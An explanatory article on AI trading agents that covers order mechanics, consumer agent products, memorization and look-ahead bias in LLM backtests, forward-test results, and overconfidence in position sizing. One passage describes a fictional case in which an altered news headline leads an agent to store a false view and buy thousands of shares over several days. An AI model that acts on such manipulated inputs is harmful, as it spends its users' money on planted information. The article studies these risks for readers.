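# AI-Assisted Trading: The Safety of Acting Automatically on Language-Model Forecasts

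## How a language-model forecast becomes a market order

AI-assisted trading is the buying and selling of shares, currencies and other assets with the help of a machine-learning model. Increasingly that model is a large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text and responds in text, including with a forecast or an order if a user asks for one. A trading agent is a system in which an LLM reads information, decides on trades and places or proposes the orders. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, reports that such systems began to appear around 2022. They are a form of algorithmic trading, a much older practice in which a computer determines at least one parameter of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity (legal definitions vary from place to place).

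The safety problem is that a trading agent may act on its own wrong answer within seconds, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer does no harm until somebody acts on it. A completed trade is also hard to undo.

### Basic market terms

An exchange keeps an order book for each stock, a running list of the prices at which traders offer to buy or sell and the number of shares at each price. Suppose buyers bid $50.00 for 200 shares of an invented company, Velmora Motors, and sellers offer 100 shares at $50.02, 300 at $50.05 and 500 at $50.10. The two-cent gap between the best bid and the best offer is the spread.

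A market order is an instruction to trade immediately at whatever prices are available in the order book. A market order to buy 300 Velmora shares takes the 100 offered at $50.02 and then 200 of those offered at $50.05, for an average of $50.04. A limit order sets the worst price the trader will accept. With a limit of $50.02, the same trader buys only 100 shares immediately, and the order for the other 200 stays in the book as a bid that may never fill.

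Liquidity is the amount that traders can buy or sell quickly without moving the price much. Velmora has little of it. An order for 900 shares would use up all three offers, and the next buyer would have to pay more than $50.10. This change in price is called the order's price impact.

Leverage means holding a position larger than one's own money could buy, either by borrowing or through contracts such as options. A trader who puts up $10,000 and borrows $30,000 holds $40,000 of shares. A 10% fall then costs $4,000, which is 40% of the trader's own money, and a 25% fall wipes out all of it. Brokers usually demand more cash or sell the shares themselves before that point.

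Researchers judge strategies mostly by their Sharpe ratio and drawdown. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate (roughly the yield on a short-term government bill), divided by the volatility of that excess return. A strategy that beats the risk-free rate by 8 percentage points a year, with a volatility of 16 points, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. Drawdown is the fall in an account's value from its highest point to a later low. An account that drops from $12,000 to $9,000 has a drawdown of 25% and needs a 33% gain to recover. The Sharpe ratio ignores the order of gains and losses, so two strategies with the same ratio can have very different drawdowns. With leverage, drawdown may matter more because it determines whether the account lasts long enough to earn the average return.

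### One headline in five steps

In this invented example, a trading agent manages a $75,000 account. At 9:31 one morning, a news service publishes the headline "Velmora Motors wins $2 billion electric bus order".

The first step is reading the text. Ordinary code receives the news feed, stamps the item with its arrival time, matches the company's name to its ticker symbol, and puts the headline into a prompt along with the current price and the account's holdings. The LLM processes the prompt and may also choose what to read next, for instance by calling a search tool to find Velmora's annual sales. Those sales matter because a $2 billion order would transform a company that sells $3 billion of vehicles a year but hardly affect one that sells $150 billion.

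The LLM then produces the forecast in a fixed format specified by the code. It might return three items, such as a prediction that the price will be higher at the close, a probability of 70%, and an expected rise of 2%. The code can check that no item is missing and that the probability is between 0 and 100%, but not whether the forecast is any good. The LLM generates the 70% as text, like the rest of the answer, and nothing in that process ensures that such forecasts come true seven times in ten.

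The third step is deciding how many shares to buy, which is a separate question from whether the price will rise. A cautious designer leaves it to a formula. Suppose the system will sell if the price falls by $2.50, and the designer wants to lose no more than 1% of the account, or $750, when that happens. Dividing $750 by $2.50 gives an order of 300 shares, or about $15,000 of stock, however confident the forecast is. The loss can still exceed $750 if the price jumps past the selling point. Other designs let the LLM choose the quantity or scale it with the stated probability, so an overconfident forecast leads to an oversized order.

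The fourth step turns "buy 300 Velmora" into a message that a broker's computer will accept. The message gives the ticker, direction, quantity, order type, any limit price and how long the order stays open. An LLM can fill in these fields through a tool call, which is a structured request that a program carries out. Ordinary code can instead build the order from the forecast and the size, which removes the chance that the model writes 3,000 for 300. Either way, code sends the message, and code on the customer's or broker's side can still block it.

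Ordinary code handles almost all of execution, the last step. The broker passes the order to an exchange or a trading firm, a matching program pairs it with offers in the order book, and a report of the completed purchase comes back. For large orders, execution software splits the total into small pieces and picks the venues. An LLM may monitor the results and decide to cancel or change what remains. Researchers have often given this step little attention. Xia and colleagues counted 80 systems tested from decision through to trading result, of which only 47 included explicit transaction costs. These costs matter because a trader who acts on a correct forecast of a small rise can still lose money after paying the spread.

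Many agents keep a memory of past events and trades, so the result of one trade feeds into the next decision, and the five steps can be days apart. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional case in which an agent receives an altered headline on day 1 about an upgrade of NVIDIA, the chip company. The agent stores a favourable view of the stock, buys 2,000 shares on day 3 and buys another 1,000 on day 5, by which time the headline may have long since left the feed.

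### Three degrees of delegation

The same steps can run with very different amounts of human involvement. With the least automation, the model summarises the Velmora news and gives its 70% forecast, and a person decides whether to trade, chooses the size and enters the order. With more automation, the model drafts the order for 300 shares, and a person approves or rejects it. With the most automation, the model trades alone within limits that a person set beforehand, and the person learns of the purchase afterwards.

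More automation leaves fewer chances to stop a bad forecast from causing a loss. A person who types in the order has several chances to doubt it, while a person who only clicks an approval button has one. When the model trades alone, only automatic checks can stop the order.

The middle degree, in which the customer approves each order, is also the least stable of the three. A customer who gets forty approval requests a day and accepts each within a second has in practice let the model trade alone. Delay also gives the customer a good reason to switch approvals off. If other traders move Velmora's price within a minute of the headline, a customer who approves the order after lunch buys at the new price.

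### What separates LLM agents from older trading programs

Conventional rule-based algorithms already trade without a person approving each order. One might buy 300 shares whenever the price falls 5% below its 20-day average and sell them when the price returns to that average. The rule may be a poor one, but anyone with access to the code can read it and run it on old prices to find out exactly what it would have done.

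Ren and colleagues argue that existing oversight of trading systems depends on this kind of transparency, and that LLM agents lack it. Nobody has written down the logic of an LLM's decision, which comes from billions of numerical parameters. The agent will give a fluent explanation for buying Velmora, but that explanation can misstate what drove the order.

An LLM can give different answers to the same input because it commonly draws each next word, or piece of a word, at random from a set of weighted candidates. The same headline and prompt may produce a forecast of 70% on one run and 55% on the next. If the agent buys only above 60%, it will buy after the first run but not after the second. A single successful test is therefore weaker evidence than it would be for a fixed rule, so testers have to repeat the run many times and look at the spread of outcomes.

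A third difficulty is that most users access an LLM over the internet, on computers run by the company that made it, and that company can update the model. The version a firm tested may therefore not be the one it now trades with, even if the firm hasn't changed any of its own code. A firm that runs a downloaded model on its own machines avoids this difficulty but still faces the other two.

Trading agents can also be trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program trades in a simulated or historical market, receives a numerical reward such as profit, and adjusts itself to earn more. The finished program's logic is as hard to read as an LLM's. However, it typically works on prices and volumes instead of news text, the firm that trained it usually holds the only copy, and its developers can freeze it and set it to give the same action for the same input. Some researchers now use reinforcement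 learning to tune LLMs directly on trading rewards, and the resulting systems are LLM agents in the sense used here.

### Present use

The clearest public case of the highest degree of delegation is a consumer product from the American brokerage Robinhood. On 27 May 2026, Robinhood (2026) announced that customers could connect their own AI agents to its trading platform through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets an authorised agent use outside data and services. The customer opens a dedicated account, and the agent can spend only the money in it. Robinhood sends a notification after every trade, shows a live feed of the agent's activity, and provides a button that disconnects the agent. At launch, agents could trade only shares.

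These limits cap what a customer can lose, but the quality of the decisions still depends on the outside agent. Robinhood tells customers that it does not control, supervise or audit those agents, that they may place orders without the customer's input on each one, and that their strategies may be hard to stop in real time. The Information reported in July 2026 that an agent can analyse holdings across all of a customer's Robinhood accounts, although it can trade in only one. By then Robinhood had added options, which can bring leverage into an account that began with only shares.

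A version for people with no technical knowledge followed on 29 September, when Robinhood (2026) announced agents inside its own app. Customers must approve each trade by default but can turn this requirement off at any time, so moving from the middle degree of automation to the highest takes one change of a setting. The company also promised "Loops", standing instructions that an agent carries out repeatedly, overnight if the customer wishes. In *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, Roberts (2026) describes seeing a demonstration in which the user chose from two OpenAI models and one Anthropic model and could cap how much the agent trades at a time. Roberts also notes that legal liability for a failure remains unclear.

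Robinhood counted more than 70,000 agentic accounts by early July, compared with 27.7 million customers in total. By late September, it reported that over 150,000 customers had such accounts, about 0.5% of its roughly 29 million. Chief executive Vlad Tenev said on the 27 October earnings call that agentic accounts held over $250 million (金融界, *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会*, 2026, in Chinese). That was about 0.06% of the nearly $400 billion on the platform, or an average of some $1,700 for each customer who had an agentic account in September.

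Robinhood reported that agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day. Looking up a price or checking a balance also counts as a use, so the figure does not necessarily mean 30 million transactions, although Roberts interpreted it that way. It works out at about 200 uses per customer per day, which fits software that constantly checks the market far better than it fits 200 daily trades. Robinhood vice president Abhishek Fatehpuria told The Information that some customers seemed to use their agents mainly for research, and that others were setting agents against each other, or against themselves, to see which did better.

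Roberts lists eToro, Public and Coinbase as other companies that offer similar connections. Through a partnership with the exchange Kalshi, the investing app Public extended its agents in September to prediction markets, where people trade contracts on real-world events. Grigera Naón (2026) reported in *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up* that the agents can trade those contracts or use their prices as a signal for the rest of a portfolio.

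Professional firms use LLMs widely but give them limited autonomy. *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026) covers a survey in which nearly half of the firms had generative AI in production. Banks are using LLMs to help build bots that answer clients' requests for currency prices, according to *Next-gen FX* (Parsons, 2026). If the LLM only helps write the bot, the bot is ordinary code that staff can read and test before it quotes prices. At the asset manager Acadian, AI-driven execution works alongside human oversight, according to its deputy CIO, Alex Voitenok, in *AI Expands Scope of Buy-Side Trading* (Lyudvig, 2026).

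Professional traders expect this to last. *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), a November article in the trade publication Risk.net, gives their reasons as the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Traders have an obvious interest in that answer, but it may still be right about their own work, since a fund selling a very large block of shares often needs to know whom to call. A customer with $1,700 in a dedicated account has no such need and can already let an agent trade alone.

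## Telling real forecasting skill from remembered history

Much of the research on LLM trading goes back to *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, a 2023 study by Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Yuehua Tang. In the study, ChatGPT's judgements of news headlines predicted the next day's stock returns. The effect shrank as the use of LLMs spread, according to the survey by Ren and colleagues.

Lopez-Lira and Tang used headlines from after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data end, so ChatGPT could not have learned how the stocks reacted. This left only a short period to study, and many later researchers used earlier years that the training data covered. A backtest tries a strategy on past data, while a forward test uses events that happen after the model's training has ended and its user has fixed the strategy. The two kinds of test have produced very different results for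 how well LLMs trade.

### Four ways a backtest can mislead

Look-ahead bias is the error of testing a forecast with information that was not available on the forecast date. Before LLMs, it usually came from careless data handling, such as using a company's annual profit in a January forecast when the company did not publish the figure until March. An LLM's forecast can have this bias even when every input is correctly dated, because the model's parameters hold later information. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) gives the example of a 2007 article about housing. A model trained only on text from before the 2008 crisis might classify the article as optimistic, while a model trained on accounts of the crisis might classify it as negative.

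Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, describe an extreme case of a model recalling a price move instead of forecasting it. Kodak's shares rose about 318% during trading on 29 July 2020, the day after the company announced a government loan to make drug ingredients. The researchers gave Meta's Llama-3.3-70B only the company's name, its ticker and that date, and asked whether the stock had gone up or down. The model put a probability of about 99.99% on "up". Across many companies, this kind of recall fell almost to zero for dates after the model's training cutoff.

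Overfitting, which means tuning a strategy to accidents in past data, is a different error and can occur even with a model that remembers nothing. Suppose a developer tests 100 worthless strategies, each with a true Sharpe ratio of zero, on one year of prices. Luck alone spreads the measured ratios around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. If the strategies are independent, the highest measured ratio will be about 2.5 on average. If the developer publishes only that strategy, its backtest will look impressive, but it should earn no excess return next year. With an LLM, every change of prompt, model, stock list or start date counts as another try. The deflated Sharpe ratio corrects for the number of tries, but Ren and colleagues found no study in their survey that reported it.

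Survivorship bias comes from testing only on companies that are still around. A backtest that starts in 2010 with today's index members leaves out firms that have since gone bankrupt or shrunk, so even random purchases look good. Xia and colleagues examined 80 trading systems. A control for this bias was reported for 48 of them, and a data split that put the test period after the development period was reported for 50.

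Ignoring trading costs inflates results most for strategies that trade often. A strategy that gains 0.10% a day before costs and replaces its holdings daily will lose money if each round of buying and selling costs 0.12%. Ren and colleagues cite a review of 164 papers on LLMs in finance, in which no more than 28% of the papers discussed this bias or any other single bias.

A forward test removes look-ahead bias and most survivorship bias, since nobody yet knows which companies will fail. It omits trading costs unless its designer adds them, and a researcher can still run twenty forward tests and publish only the best.

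### Why telling a model to forget does not work

The simplest remedy, a prompt such as "It is January 2010; use nothing you learned later", leaves the model's later knowledge in place. That knowledge is in the parameters, and the prompt changes only the input.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues told OpenAI's GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and predict whether American economic growth in a given quarter would exceed 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% of the time for later ones, so the instruction had no visible effect. Accuracy fell to 40% for quarters after the model's real cutoff in October 2023. That figure can cover only a few quarters, but the drop is very large.

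They also argue that a drop in accuracy would have proved little. A model that scored 60% after the instruction might have set its knowledge aside, or it might have imitated a less informed forecaster. The answers would look the same either way, so the test could not measure how well the model forecasts without that knowledge.

In a larger experiment, telling models to ignore later information helped somewhat. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models 477 questions from forecasting tournaments and measured the average squared error of their probabilities. Models did much better on questions whose answers were already in their training data. An instruction to use only information from before 2023 closed 48% of that gap, ranging from 91% on business questions to 33% on politics. Models trained to reason at length kept a larger gap than the others, but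 nearly all of their written reasoning was free of references to later events, so reading it would not have revealed the problem.

The later questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. A DeepSeek model whose training data covered those months had an error of 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose training data did not cover them, had an error of 0.204. On questions from after both models' training cutoffs, the two scored about the same.

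Hiding names and dates is another common remedy. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed the names, numbers, places and dates from an earnings call by the furniture company Ethan Allen, and GPT-4o still identified the company, quarter and year. It also recognised every masked call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft. However, Ren and colleagues describe a study by Paul Glasserman and Caden Lin in which GPT-3.5 produced better returns from anonymised headlines than from the originals, even within its training period. General knowledge about the companies apparently interfered with the model's forecasts more than knowledge of the future improved them.

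Some researchers correct the model's answers while it is running. The method in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) subtracts what a prompt makes the model recall, and Ren and colleagues report that it cut inflated backtest returns by up to 67.1%. Others train new models only on text from before a fixed date, which is expensive but prevents the models from memorizing what happened afterward.

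### How much of the measured profit is memory

*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five published trading agents, all built on GPT-4o, on NASDAQ-100 stocks from April to September 2021, well inside the model's training period, and again from July to December 2024, well after it. The market rose by nearly the same amount in both periods, 13.79% and 13.35%, but in the later one the agents' Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower and their total returns were 50% to 72% lower.

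This comparison is weaker evidence than five separate results would be, because all five agents used the same model in the same two half-years. Half a year is also too short to measure a Sharpe ratio well. But Li and colleagues found further evidence that memory was the cause when they altered the agents' inputs, for example by removing an earnings report or replacing a price history with a random one. An agent that relies on its inputs should often change its forecast when they change. The least responsive agent, FinMem, kept 82% of its predictions, and the most responsive kept 69%. An agent that nearly always answers "buy" would also keep most of its predictions, so the test supports the memory explanation but doesn't prove it.

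Models trained only on text that predates the events they forecast allow a more direct comparison. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) built a series of small models called ChronoGPT-Instruct, each trained only on text published up to a certain year. They sorted each year's news headlines from 2007 to mid-2023 into favourable, unfavourable and unclear, using a version trained on earlier text. Their simulated portfolio bought the stocks with favourable news and sold short those with unfavourable news, selling borrowed shares to profit if the price fell.

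The portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95. The same method gave 1.53 with Qwen-1.5-1.8B-Chat and 1.76 with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, two models without date limits. The portfolio's ratio is 62% of the first figure and 54% of the second, so He and colleagues conclude that at least 54% to 62% of the apparent predictability is genuine.

The genuine share is "at least" 54% or 62% because those figures assume that the ordinary models' memory of outcomes explains the whole gap. Those models were also larger and had trained on far more text, about 31 times as much in Qwen's case. If greater language ability explains part of the gap, an equally able model without look-ahead would have scored above 0.95, and the genuine share is higher.

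The argument fails if ChronoGPT-Instruct was better suited to this task in some other way, and the same experiment gives some reason to worry about that. A third ordinary model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, had a Sharpe ratio of only 0.38. Dividing 0.95 by 0.38 would make 250% of its predictability genuine, which is impossible, so differences between small models can evidently be larger than the effect of look-ahead. The 0.95 itself is more reliable, because its standard error over 16 and a half years is only about 0.25. Headlines did carry usable information in that period, but they may no longer do so.

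*Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same team, found much less bias. The models converted headlines into lists of numbers, and a separate regression, fitted only on earlier months, forecast next-day returns from those numbers. ChronoBERT, which had no access to future text, reached a Sharpe ratio of 4.80. Llama 3.1, which is more than 50 times larger and had no such limit, reached 4.90, a difference that luck could easily explain. The team calls the bias in this task modest.

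The two findings are compatible because the tasks differ. The training data probably contain little about how one of several thousand stocks moved on an ordinary day, and in the ChronoBERT test the model did not make the final forecast. The agents in *Profit Mirage* chose among large, heavily discussed companies, and Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that models remember prominent stocks better. Even on similar tasks, the size of the bias depends on the model. In *DatedGPT* (2026), look-ahead raised one model's Sharpe ratio from 3.37 to 3.52 and another's from 0.86 to 1.46.

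Gao and colleagues found that Llama's forecasts from news headlines reflected both skill and memory. The forecasts predicted returns within the model's training period, but they worked better for companies and dates that the model recalled well. An increase of one standard deviation in recall strengthened the link between forecasts and returns by about a third. This extra strength disappeared in 2024, after the model's training cutoff.

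### Finding out where a model's knowledge ends

A forward test depends on an accurate cutoff date. In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) repeatedly asked models how the market had moved after a given date and looked for the month in which they stopped recalling the outcome. Of the seven models with an official cutoff, five stopped recalling outcomes three to eight months before it, one stopped in the stated month, and one stopped a month later. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for instance, had a stated cutoff of December 2025 and a measured one of June 2025.

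If a model's measured cutoff is earlier than the vendor's date, a forward test that starts after the vendor's date is still valid. The tester could have started sooner, though, and a live agent knows less about recent months than its user may assume. A measured cutoff later than the vendor's date is the dangerous case, because the test may then cover events the model remembers. Jia's measure also detects only recall above a threshold, so the model may have fainter knowledge of later events. Starting the test after the later of the two dates is therefore safer.

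Comparisons between models are harder because their measured cutoffs ranged from December 2023 to October 2025. A contest covering early 2025 would have tested forecasting in some models and recall in others. Newer tools such as *FinCutBench* (2026) try to find each model's cutoff with questions about financial facts from every month.

Jia also attached false dates to real economic data. These dates would make no difference to a model that forecast from the data alone. But for Claude Haiku 4.5, the gap in pessimism between crisis and calm months was 49.5 percentage points larger when Jia sorted the answers by the false dates than by the true ones. A date such as October 2008 was enough to make the forecasts more pessimistic, whatever the data showed.

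### Longer and wider backtests

FINSABER, a test that Ren and colleagues summarise, addressed overfitting and survivorship bias. Its designers noted that earlier studies had typically tested three to eight stocks over a few months. When they tested more than 100 stocks over 20 years, including companies that later disappeared, the advantages reported for LLM strategies largely vanished. The strategies were too cautious when markets rose and too aggressive when they fell.

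Most of those 20 years were in the models' training data, so look-ahead should have helped the strategies, yet they still did badly. This is consistent with *Profit Mirage*, because memory can inflate results on a few famous stocks in a well-chosen half-year and still help little across a hundred stocks over two decades.

The pattern also holds for late-2026 models. In *Quant-Arena*, Qian, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had nine frontier models act as quantitative researchers on the Chinese stock market. Each model wrote code to score stocks, received feedback on 2022 and 2023 only, and then had to choose one strategy to be tested on 2024. The test deducted trading costs, including an estimate of price impact. GPT-6 Astra came first, but no model beat a portfolio that held equal amounts of every stock. This was a backtest, so any memory of 2024 would have favoured the models.

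### What forward tests have found

Forward tests remove look-ahead but are usually short. In DeepFund, nine models managed simulated funds for 24 trading days during which the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 6.9%. Ren and colleagues report that only one made money. Making money is a harsh standard in a falling market, because a fund that lost 3% would still have beaten the index.

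A 24-day test is too short to establish whether a trading agent has skill. The standard error of an annualised Sharpe ratio, which is the typical distance between the measured value and the true one, is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the test's length in years. A year has about 252 trading days, so 24 days are 0.095 years and the standard error is about 3.2. An agent with a true Sharpe ratio of 1, which would be a very good long-run record, would have a negative measured ratio in about 38% of such tests. If nine agents had no skill and their results were independent, the best of them would have a measured ratio of nearly 5 on average.

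The history of *StockBench* (2025) illustrates how fragile short tests are. Its agents traded large American stocks once a day for about four months, with no trading costs. Ren and colleagues report that most models in the first version failed to beat buy-and-hold, which means buying at the start and doing nothing. In the revised version, most models beat it. Buy-and-hold had returned only 0.4% in that test, with a drawdown of 15.2%, so a model could win largely by holding more cash while prices fell. The opposite conclusions therefore depend more on the choice of comparison than on the agents.

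Several live tests suggest that the model matters less than one might expect. Ren and colleagues report that in AI-Trader, general intelligence did not turn into trading skill, and that risk control made results hold up across markets. In another live test, Agent Market Arena, the agent's design affected profit more than the model inside it did. In *LiveTradeBench* (2025), GPT-4.1 earned the best return on stocks but lost more than 30% on prediction markets by overreacting to news. In NextFund's repeated evaluations, the ranking of models changed from quarter to quarter, as one would expect if luck decided much of the order.

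In Alpha Arena, six frontier models traded cryptocurrency perpetuals with real money. These contracts follow a coin's price, have no expiry date and allow leverage. Each time the system called a model, the model had to return a trade with its size and leverage, a justification, a confidence score and an exit plan. Most of the models lost money over the season, and their stated confidence did not track their results. Trading with real money has an advantage over simulation because the fees and prices are genuine. But the season was short, and leverage widens the gaps between the models' results without adding evidence about their skill.

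Picking the best of many models can make skill look greater than it is, even in somewhat longer tests. *AStockArena* (2026) reports results for 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Their average Sharpe ratio was 0.72, and the highest was DeepSeek V3.1's, at 2.23. The published returns imply a test of about 82 trading days, and a Sharpe ratio measured over that period has a standard error of about 1.75. The best of 13 independent strategies with true Sharpe ratios of zero would then have an expected measured ratio of about 2.9, higher than DeepSeek V3.1's.

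*Autonomous Market Intelligence* (Chen and Pu, 2026) reports the strongest positive result. Starting in April 2025, Chen and Pu had an LLM search the web each day and score every stock in the Russell 1000, an index of about 1,000 large American companies, before the market opened. A simulated portfolio of the 20 highest-scoring stocks gained about 50% by January 2026, with a Sharpe ratio of 2.43, while the index gained 26%. After adjustment for the market and other known sources of return, the portfolio gained an extra 0.184% a day, and estimated trading costs took less than a tenth of that. But the model could not identify losers, since its lowest-ranked stocks did about as well as the market.

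This test avoided most of the faults described above. It had no look-ahead, covered about 1,000 stocks and considered trading costs. The extra return had a t-statistic of 2.46, meaning it was 2.46 standard errors above zero. Luck alone would produce a value that far from zero about once in 70 tries. That would be good evidence if Chen and Pu's test were the only one of its kind, but many teams are now testing LLM strategies, and those with good results have more reason to publish. The extra return also shrank quickly when the portfolio included more than the top few stocks, so the result depends on how many stocks the researchers chose to include.

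A longer record would help, but it would have to be very long. The expected result of a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 takes about four years to reach two standard errors above zero, and with a ratio of 0.5 it takes sixteen. Robinhood opened its platform to customers' agents in May 2026, so no agent there can have such a record yet. Chen and Pu always used the latest version of their model, so even their nine months of results come from a succession of models, and a customer who copied the strategy today would be using a different one.

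## Turning a model's confidence into the size of a bet

A trader whose forecasts are right more often than wrong can still lose almost everything by staking too much on each one. How much to stake depends on how likely the forecast is to come true, and some trading agents take that probability, such as the 70% in the Velmora example, directly from the LLM's answer.

### Calibration and accuracy

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the forecasts come true. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 events a probability of 70%, about 70 of them will happen. Accuracy is the share of forecasts that turn out right. A model that is right 60% of the time but always states 90% confidence is somewhat accurate but poorly calibrated. A model that gives every stock a 53% chance of rising, in a market where 53% of stocks do rise, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a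 trader choose between them.

The Brier score is sensitive to both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. Suppose a model gives each of ten events a probability of 90%, and six of them happen. Those six contribute (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 each and the other four contribute 0.9² = 0.81 each, for an average of 0.33. A probability of 60% each time would have scored 0.24. Answering 50% every time, which requires no knowledge, scores 0.25, so the overconfident model does worse than that even though it was right more often than not.

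### From a probability to a stake

Poor calibration becomes a safety problem once a formula turns stated confidence directly into the size of an order. The best-known such formula is the Kelly criterion, published in 1956, which gives the fraction of an account to stake for the fastest long-run growth. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) writes it as (rp − (1 − p)) / r, where p is the probability of winning and r is the profit on each dollar staked. For an even-odds bet, r is 1 and the formula reduces to 2p − 1. With a 60% chance of winning, the stake is 20% of the account, and with a 50% chance it is zero.

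Suppose a model gives a probability of 90% for forecasts that come true 60% of the time. For an even-odds bet, the formula gives a stake of 80% of the account, so a win multiplies the account by 1.8 and a loss multiplies it by 0.2. The table shows what happens to $10,000 after ten such bets with the typical result of six wins and four losses.

| How the system sets the stake | Share of account staked | Typical change per bet | $10,000 after ten bets |
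|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly, using the stated 90% | 80% | −25% | $544 |
| Half of that Kelly stake | 40% | −0.2% | $9,758 |
| Kelly, using the true 60% | 20% | +2.0% | $12,231 |
| Fixed small stake | 1% | +0.2% | $10,197 |

With an 80% stake, average wealth across all possible sequences of wins and losses grows by 16% per bet, because a few long winning streaks produce enormous sums. But most accounts shrink to almost nothing, so a developer who looks only at the average return per bet could approve a system that ruins most of its users.

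Much smaller errors also do damage. If the true chance is 60%, repeatedly staking more than about 39% of the account loses money over time. A stated probability of 70% leads to a stake of 40%, so ten points of overconfidence are enough to make useful forecasts lose money. Underconfidence does far less harm. A stated probability of 55% leads to a 10% stake, and the account still grows by about 1.5% per bet.

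When the odds are not even, the bettor also has to beat the market's estimate. Grady and colleagues show that a Kelly bettor's account grows only if the bettor's probabilities are closer to the truth than those implied by the odds. A fairly well-calibrated model can still lose if the market is better calibrated.

The example overstates the danger of buying ordinary shares, because a wrong forecast usually costs a few per cent of the stake rather than all of it. It fits prediction-market contracts and options better, since both can expire worthless. Leverage brings share trading closer to the example by increasing the percentage of the stake that a wrong forecast can cost.

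### How overconfident the models are

Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested five models on 300 questions from KalshiBench, a set drawn from the prediction market Kalshi. The questions closed after the models' knowledge cutoffs, and the prompt told the models to be calibrated. All five were overconfident, with average confidence of 74% to 82% but accuracy of only 64% to 69%. When their confidence was above 90%, they were wrong 15% to 32% of the time. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had a better Brier score than a forecaster who gave every question a 40% chance of "yes", which was the share of questions that resolved "yes".

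Nel also concludes that extra reasoning makes calibration worse, because GPT-5.2, which ran with extended reasoning, had the worst Brier score (0.433, against 0.227 for Claude Opus 4.5). The evidence is weak because Nel compared different models, not the same model with and without extended reasoning.

GPT-5.2's score may also be partly due to an ambiguous prompt, which asked for the probability that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 gave a number below 50% only once in 300 questions. Yet it must often have answered "no", because it was right 65% of the time and always answering "yes" would have been right only 40% of the time. It was apparently giving its confidence in its chosen answer, and the scoring then treated a confident "no" as a confident "yes". Subtracting accuracy from average confidence avoids this problem. By that measure, GPT-5.2 was overconfident by about 15 percentage points,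 Qwen3-235B by 16 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 4.5.

Those models date from 2025, and newer ones may be better calibrated. KellyBench tested five somewhat newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, in a simulation of betting on the 2023–24 English Premier League football season. Each model made five runs through the season, building its own statistical forecasts and choosing its stakes against real bookmakers' odds. All five lost money on average, from 8% for GPT-5.4 to 90% for Kimi K2.5, and six of the 25 runs lost everything. The models may even have had an advantage from remembering real results, since GPT-5.4 wrote in one run that it knew the result of a match.

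Grady and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to forecasts that were worse than the bookmakers'. The bookmakers' margin of about 5% made the task harder, and poor staking made many of the losses worse. In nine runs the agent used no principled rule for its stakes, and in seven it wrote code for the Kelly formula but never used it. In one run, Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for staking a quarter of the Kelly amount but didn't call it, and accidentally bet 98% of its remaining money on Burnley against Luton. This is a good reason to have ordinary code set the stake rather than rely on the model to apply a formula, even one it can write correctly.

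Nobody has measured how much money overconfident LLMs lose through position sizing in live trading, and Ren and colleagues list the question as untested. KellyBench comes closest, but it is a simulation in which bad forecasts and bad bet sizing both contributed to the losses. Alpha Arena used real money, but showed only that the models' confidence did not track their results.

### Steady leanings

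A model may also predict that nearly every stock will move in the same direction. This affects the total size of the bet, because ten purchases that all depend on a rising market are close to one large purchase.

In *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) recorded daily calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large American-listed stocks, mostly technology companies, from February to November 2026. Only 1.8% of Claude's calls were Sells, compared with 8.5% of Gemini's and 27.5% of DeepSeek's. When all three made a call on the same stock, all three calls were Buys 97.0% of the time in calm markets and 95.6% of the time after the market had fallen over the previous month or so. These figures leave out cases where a model recommended holding, so they somewhat overstate how bullish the calls were.

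Some systems raise their confidence when models agree. Zhang's data suggest that agreement adds almost nothing, because the three models' errors had a correlation of 0.96 and together they were worth about 1.03 independent forecasters. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, while three independent models of the same accuracy would have reached 64.9%. At even odds, a system that assumed independence would stake 30% of the account instead of the correct 20%.

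The evidence that LLMs favour technology stocks and large companies is narrower than researchers often suggest. In *Your AI, Not Your View*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave six models equal numbers of invented arguments for buying and selling each of 427 prominent stocks, and asked them ten times per stock whether to buy or sell. Their preference score is 0 if a model splits its answers evenly and 1 if it gives the same answer every time. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 0.86 for the largest quarter of companies and 0.67 for the smallest, and most of the other models showed the same tendency more weakly. Technology scored highest only for DeepSeek-V3, and no sector scored highest across the models generally.

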